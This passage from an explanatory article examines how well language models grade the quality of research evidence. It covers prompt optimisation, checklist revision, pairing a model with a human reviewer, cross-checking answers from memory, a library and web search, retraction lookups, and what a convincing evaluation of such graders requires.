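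Training may help with this. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models in the steps of evidence-based medicine and scores each step separately. When two automated judges were compared, answers scored about 90% for asking the right question but only 44% to 48% for appraising the evidence. The judges agreed moderately on appraisal (kappa 0.58), so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

Newer models probably avoid some of the older models' errors. Pooling the CPR trials is easy for a model that can write and run code, and current models handle long papers much better than HuatuoGPT-o1-70B did. It is harder to predict whether they have also become more sceptical. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol always favoured the observer with the better track record, but the prompt stated those records. A model reading the school trial has to find the missing test results without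 being told about them, and then change its answer accordingly.

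## What makes model grading more reliable, and how can that be shown?

The best-supported remedies involve a person or a database in the grading. In one test, a model caught about three quarters of a human rater's mistakes. Models working from memory miss most retracted papers, but a research catalogue flagged nearly all of a sample of them. Attempts to improve prompts have had mixed results. Fixed rules and grouping reports by trial also help, but published tests of any remedy rarely describe the safeguards that would make their results convincing.

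### Letting a program write the prompt

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's grades, and researchers usually write prompts by trial and error. In *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) used a program called GEPA to write the prompts instead.

GEPA has one model grade example trials with known ratings. A second model reads the results and suggests a better prompt, and the cycle repeats. GEPA keeps several promising prompts instead of only the one with the best average, because a prompt that handles a few difficult examples well may lead to a better one later. For each of the seven areas in RoB 1, the team supplied 18 examples for writing prompts and 12 for checking them, split equally between low, unclear and high risk.

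The researchers then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare GEPA's prompts with three handwritten ones on 100 trials. GEPA's prompts were 79% accurate on whether the assignment was random and 78% accurate on selective reporting, about 30 to 40 percentage points better than the best handwritten prompt. In four other areas, they were within about ten points of the best handwritten prompt. On missing data, they were only 39% accurate, while the handwritten prompts were 55% to 68% accurate.

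The gain on selective reporting is less impressive than it looks because published reviewers had rated 89 of the 100 trials low risk, so a model that always answered "low" would have scored 89%. Claude's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero.

The scoring may also have exaggerated both large gains. Two of the handwritten prompts allowed the answers "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no", and Li and colleagues counted both "probably" answers as "unclear". In RoB 2, "probably yes" has the same effect as "yes". A model that answered "probably yes" for a sound trial would have lost the point because of the conversion.

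GEPA's prompts made models require explicit detail, which helps explain the poor result on missing data, where reviewers had rated most trials low risk. This strictness was sometimes justified. One trial report mentioned "pre-labelled envelopes" for assigning patients, and the published reviewers rated the concealment low risk. The model answered "unclear" because the report gave no detail on whether the envelopes were sealed, numbered or opaque, and Li's team agreed with the model.

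### Rewriting the checklist

Sometimes the checklist itself is the problem. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) examines a 21-item checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time, such as how their symptoms develop after a trauma. One item asked whether a study reported the size of each group for every statistical model the researchers had tried. Language models often answered "yes" after finding the sizes for just one statistical model.

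The team split this item in two, clarified others and dropped four. On 38 studies of post-traumatic stress, GPT-5 mini's kappa with human experts rose from 0.52 to 0.73. The kappas for four open-weight models rose from 0.31–0.40 to 0.42–0.52.

Part of this gain comes from dropping items that had caused disagreement, and the team had found the problems using the same 38 studies. With the new checklist, kappas were similar (0.41 to 0.72) on studies of school achievement and teenage delinquency, but nobody tested the old checklist on those studies.

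Higher agreement on individual items didn't always produce a better ranking of the studies. The correlation between GPT-5 mini's ranking and the experts' fell from 0.63 to 0.41 on the post-traumatic stress studies, although it rose for the other four models.

### Pairing a model with a person

Systematic reviewers usually have two people rate each study separately and then settle their differences. Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (2024), tested whether a model could do some of the second person's work. If the model's rating matches the first person's, that rating stands, and the second person rates only the items where the two differ.

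The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 112 systematic reviews and 56 randomised trials. PRISMA covers how fully a review reports its methods, AMSTAR covers how well it was carried out, and PRECIS-2 covers how closely a trial resembles everyday care. The table shows how often ratings matched the consensus of two people, with the percentage of ratings settled without a further check in brackets.

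| Checklist | One person | Best single model | All nine model runs agree | Person and model agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 70% | 88% (26%) | 96% (65%) |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% | 89% (16%) | 95% (70%) |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 55% | 79% (12%) | 86% (29%) |

A mediocre grader can still be a useful second reader if it makes different mistakes from the first reader. In the PRISMA figures for a person and a model, the model was Claude 2, which was right only 70% of the time by itself. The first person made 338 mistakes in 3,024 ratings, and Claude 2 disagreed with 251 of those mistakes (74%). It also disagreed with 803 correct ratings. The second person would therefore need to check 1,054 ratings instead of 3,024, and 87 mistakes would go unchecked.

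The first person helped decide the consensus, so the pair looks more accurate than it would against independent experts. These numbers may also overstate how much time the second person saves, because checking even a few items can mean reading most of the paper. The people in this test rated each item without seeing the model's answer, which could have swayed their ratings.

Pairing saved little work on PRECIS-2, where the two human raters initially agreed on only 57% of ratings. Overall risk of bias is probably more like PRECIS-2 than PRISMA in this respect, since reviewers often disagree about it too.

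### Comparing answers from different sources

Someone asking a chatbot about magnesium usually can't pair it with an expert, but a system can instead compare answers based on different information. In *CLEAR*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) had a model answer each medical question once from memory, once from a fixed library of medical texts and once from a web search. The model also labelled each web source as high, medium or low quality, based on its authority, date and type of content.

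Suppose that memory and the library both indicate that magnesium doesn't help with sleep, but the web search suggests that it does. CLEAR keeps the answer that magnesium doesn't help unless the web evidence passes further checks. If the model initially favours the web answer, CLEAR switches to it only if at least one web source is high quality and a second search supports the change. If the model initially favours the other answer, CLEAR reopens the question only if there is at least one high-quality web source or two medium-quality ones.

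The caution makes sense, because o3-mini's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 92.4% to 87.8% when it relied on the web alone. With the full system, it reached 92.7%.

CLEAR helped the small model Qwen-3.5-9B more than it helped o3-mini. On a set of specialist exam questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 66.9% with the best conventional method to 73.7% with CLEAR, and to 78.2% with a version that planned several searches. On the same questions, o3-mini's accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 85.0% with CLEAR, and its score on realistic health conversations fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

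Another large gain is harder to interpret. On questions based on published patient cases, o3-mini's score rose from 71.3 to 82.4. But the web search had found the original case report for 60% of the diagnosis questions and 75% of the treatment questions, so the model may often have read what the doctors concluded.

Wang and colleagues measured whether CLEAR's final answers were right, but they didn't compare its quality labels with experts' grades or test the system without the labels. CLEAR may therefore improve answers mainly by comparing three attempts, even if it grades sources poorly.

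### Looking it up

A chatbot can check a database for retractions instead of relying on memory or guessing. Gracia took a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and looked them up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. OpenAlex had records for 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. The offline models that Thelwall tested recognised fewer than one in five retracted papers.

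A retraction look-up in 2023 would not have flagged the French hydroxychloroquine study, because the study had not yet been retracted. Gracia's sample also excluded recent retractions, which databases may not have recorded yet.

The tool also has to apply the check to every source it uses. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers flagged by OpenAlex, but it had still cited some retracted papers in the magazine's test. Tay found that models can ignore even a retraction stamp, so developers should check uploaded files too. A program could read the paper's title or identification number and look up whether it has been retracted before the text goes to the model.

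Trial registries could also help a grader detect selective reporting, because researchers often register a trial's planned outcomes before it starts. If the registry listed time to fall asleep as the main outcome of a magnesium trial, but the paper emphasised overall sleep quality, a grader should flag that the researchers may have picked the better result.

There is less evidence that checking trial registries improves grades. When Nyrhi and colleagues gave models the published verdict on selective reporting, the models' overall agreement with reviewers barely improved. A registry check might therefore make the judgment of selective reporting more accurate without changing the final grade much.

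### What an imperfect grader does for a reader

Suppose a research agent writes a report with 100 cited claims, 30 of which rest on weak evidence. A grader with 70% sensitivity flags 70% of the weak claims, and with 80% specificity it correctly passes 80% of the others:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Adequate evidence | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

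This grader has a kappa of 0.48, well above the 0.22 that ChatGPT-4o reached on overall risk of bias. A reader with time to check 35 claims would find 21 weak ones by checking those the grader flagged, compared with about 10 by choosing 35 at random.

But nine of the 65 claims it passes (14%) are still weak. That is better than 30%, though a reader who assumes unflagged claims are approved may trust those nine more than before. A reader who ignores every flagged claim would also miss 14 that have adequate support.

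As with retraction warnings, a flag is less likely to be correct when the problem is rare. If only five of the 100 claims were weak, more than four in five of this grader's flags would be false alarms.

A second grader of the same quality would catch some of the weak claims that the first one misses. If their errors were independent, flagging every claim that either one rates as weak would miss only about three of the 30 weak claims, but it would flag more than half of the report. Two language models are also unlikely to make independent errors, since the three in Thelwall's test mostly missed the same papers.

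### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test starts with grades from at least two experts who haven't seen the model's answers. It should also report how often the experts agreed before discussing their differences, to provide a benchmark for the model's score. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (2026) goes further by comparing models with junior researchers, senior experts and the papers' own authors, although it covers only 17 articles. Having models check their own work provides much weaker evidence. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) cites several studies that did this.

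Evaluations should report results for each grade, since a single figure can hide a failure to recognise weak studies. Li and colleagues argue that accuracy is a better guide than kappa when nearly all trials have the same rating. But in their test of selective reporting, a model that always answered "low" would have been more accurate than Claude.

The rheumatology study used another statistic, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be very low in such cases even when raters usually agree. But AC1 can be too high. It would give the model that always answered "low" a score of about 0.88 out of 1, while kappa would give it 0. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for detecting weak studies would make it obvious that this model missed all of them, because its sensitivity would be 0%.

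The test also needs enough weak studies. If a model catches 21 of 30 weak studies, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 52% to 83%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 320 weak studies, or more than 1,000 studies in total if 30% are weak.

Researchers should repeat each test, even with the temperature set to zero. In the study by Woelfle and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus gave the same PRISMA rating twice only 80% of the time at that setting. GPT-3.5 was the most consistent of the five models, at 94%, but also the least accurate, at 63%. Huang and colleagues ran each of the ten models in their LogiMed-RoB test only once because of the cost, so some of the small differences between them may be due to chance.

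Tests also need to cover current models, which is difficult when journals take so long to publish. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) finished *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, a study of 29 trials, in February 2025, but it came out in September 2026. Researchers can partly solve this by publishing their questions and code so that others can run the same test on newer models, but the answers may then end up in those models' training data.

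The safest test material is therefore newer than the model's training data. A team could have a model grade a set of trials while human reviewers are still working on them, then compare the results once the review is finished. A model with web access would also be unable to look up the reviewers' published ratings, the way CLEAR found the original case reports.

Tests outside medicine matter because many questions people ask chatbots have nothing to do with randomised trials. Van der Kuil and colleagues included education and delinquency, but their checklist measures how fully a paper reports its methods, and a paper can fully report a badly designed study. An economist judging a study of minimum wages, or a historian judging a letter, would ask different questions from those in RoB 2.

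Finally, researchers should set aside the test material before improving their prompts. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 trials, and each prompt has a long-run accuracy of 60%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 69% by luck. In practice the errors would overlap, so the inflation would be smaller, but the best prompt would still probably score lower on new trials.

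Published studies almost never report locking the test set before adjusting prompts. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 studies containing 440 evaluations of models on systematic review tasks, including finding papers, extracting data and judging quality. In 99.8% of the evaluations, the researchers didn't report taking this precaution. Some may have done so without mentioning it, but readers can't tell.

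On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.12 for reporting a plan written in advance and 0.30 for details of the model. Without those details, others can't repeat a test or know which model its results apply to. The researchers still described the model as ready for practical use in 47.5% of the evaluations, nearly always with qualifications.
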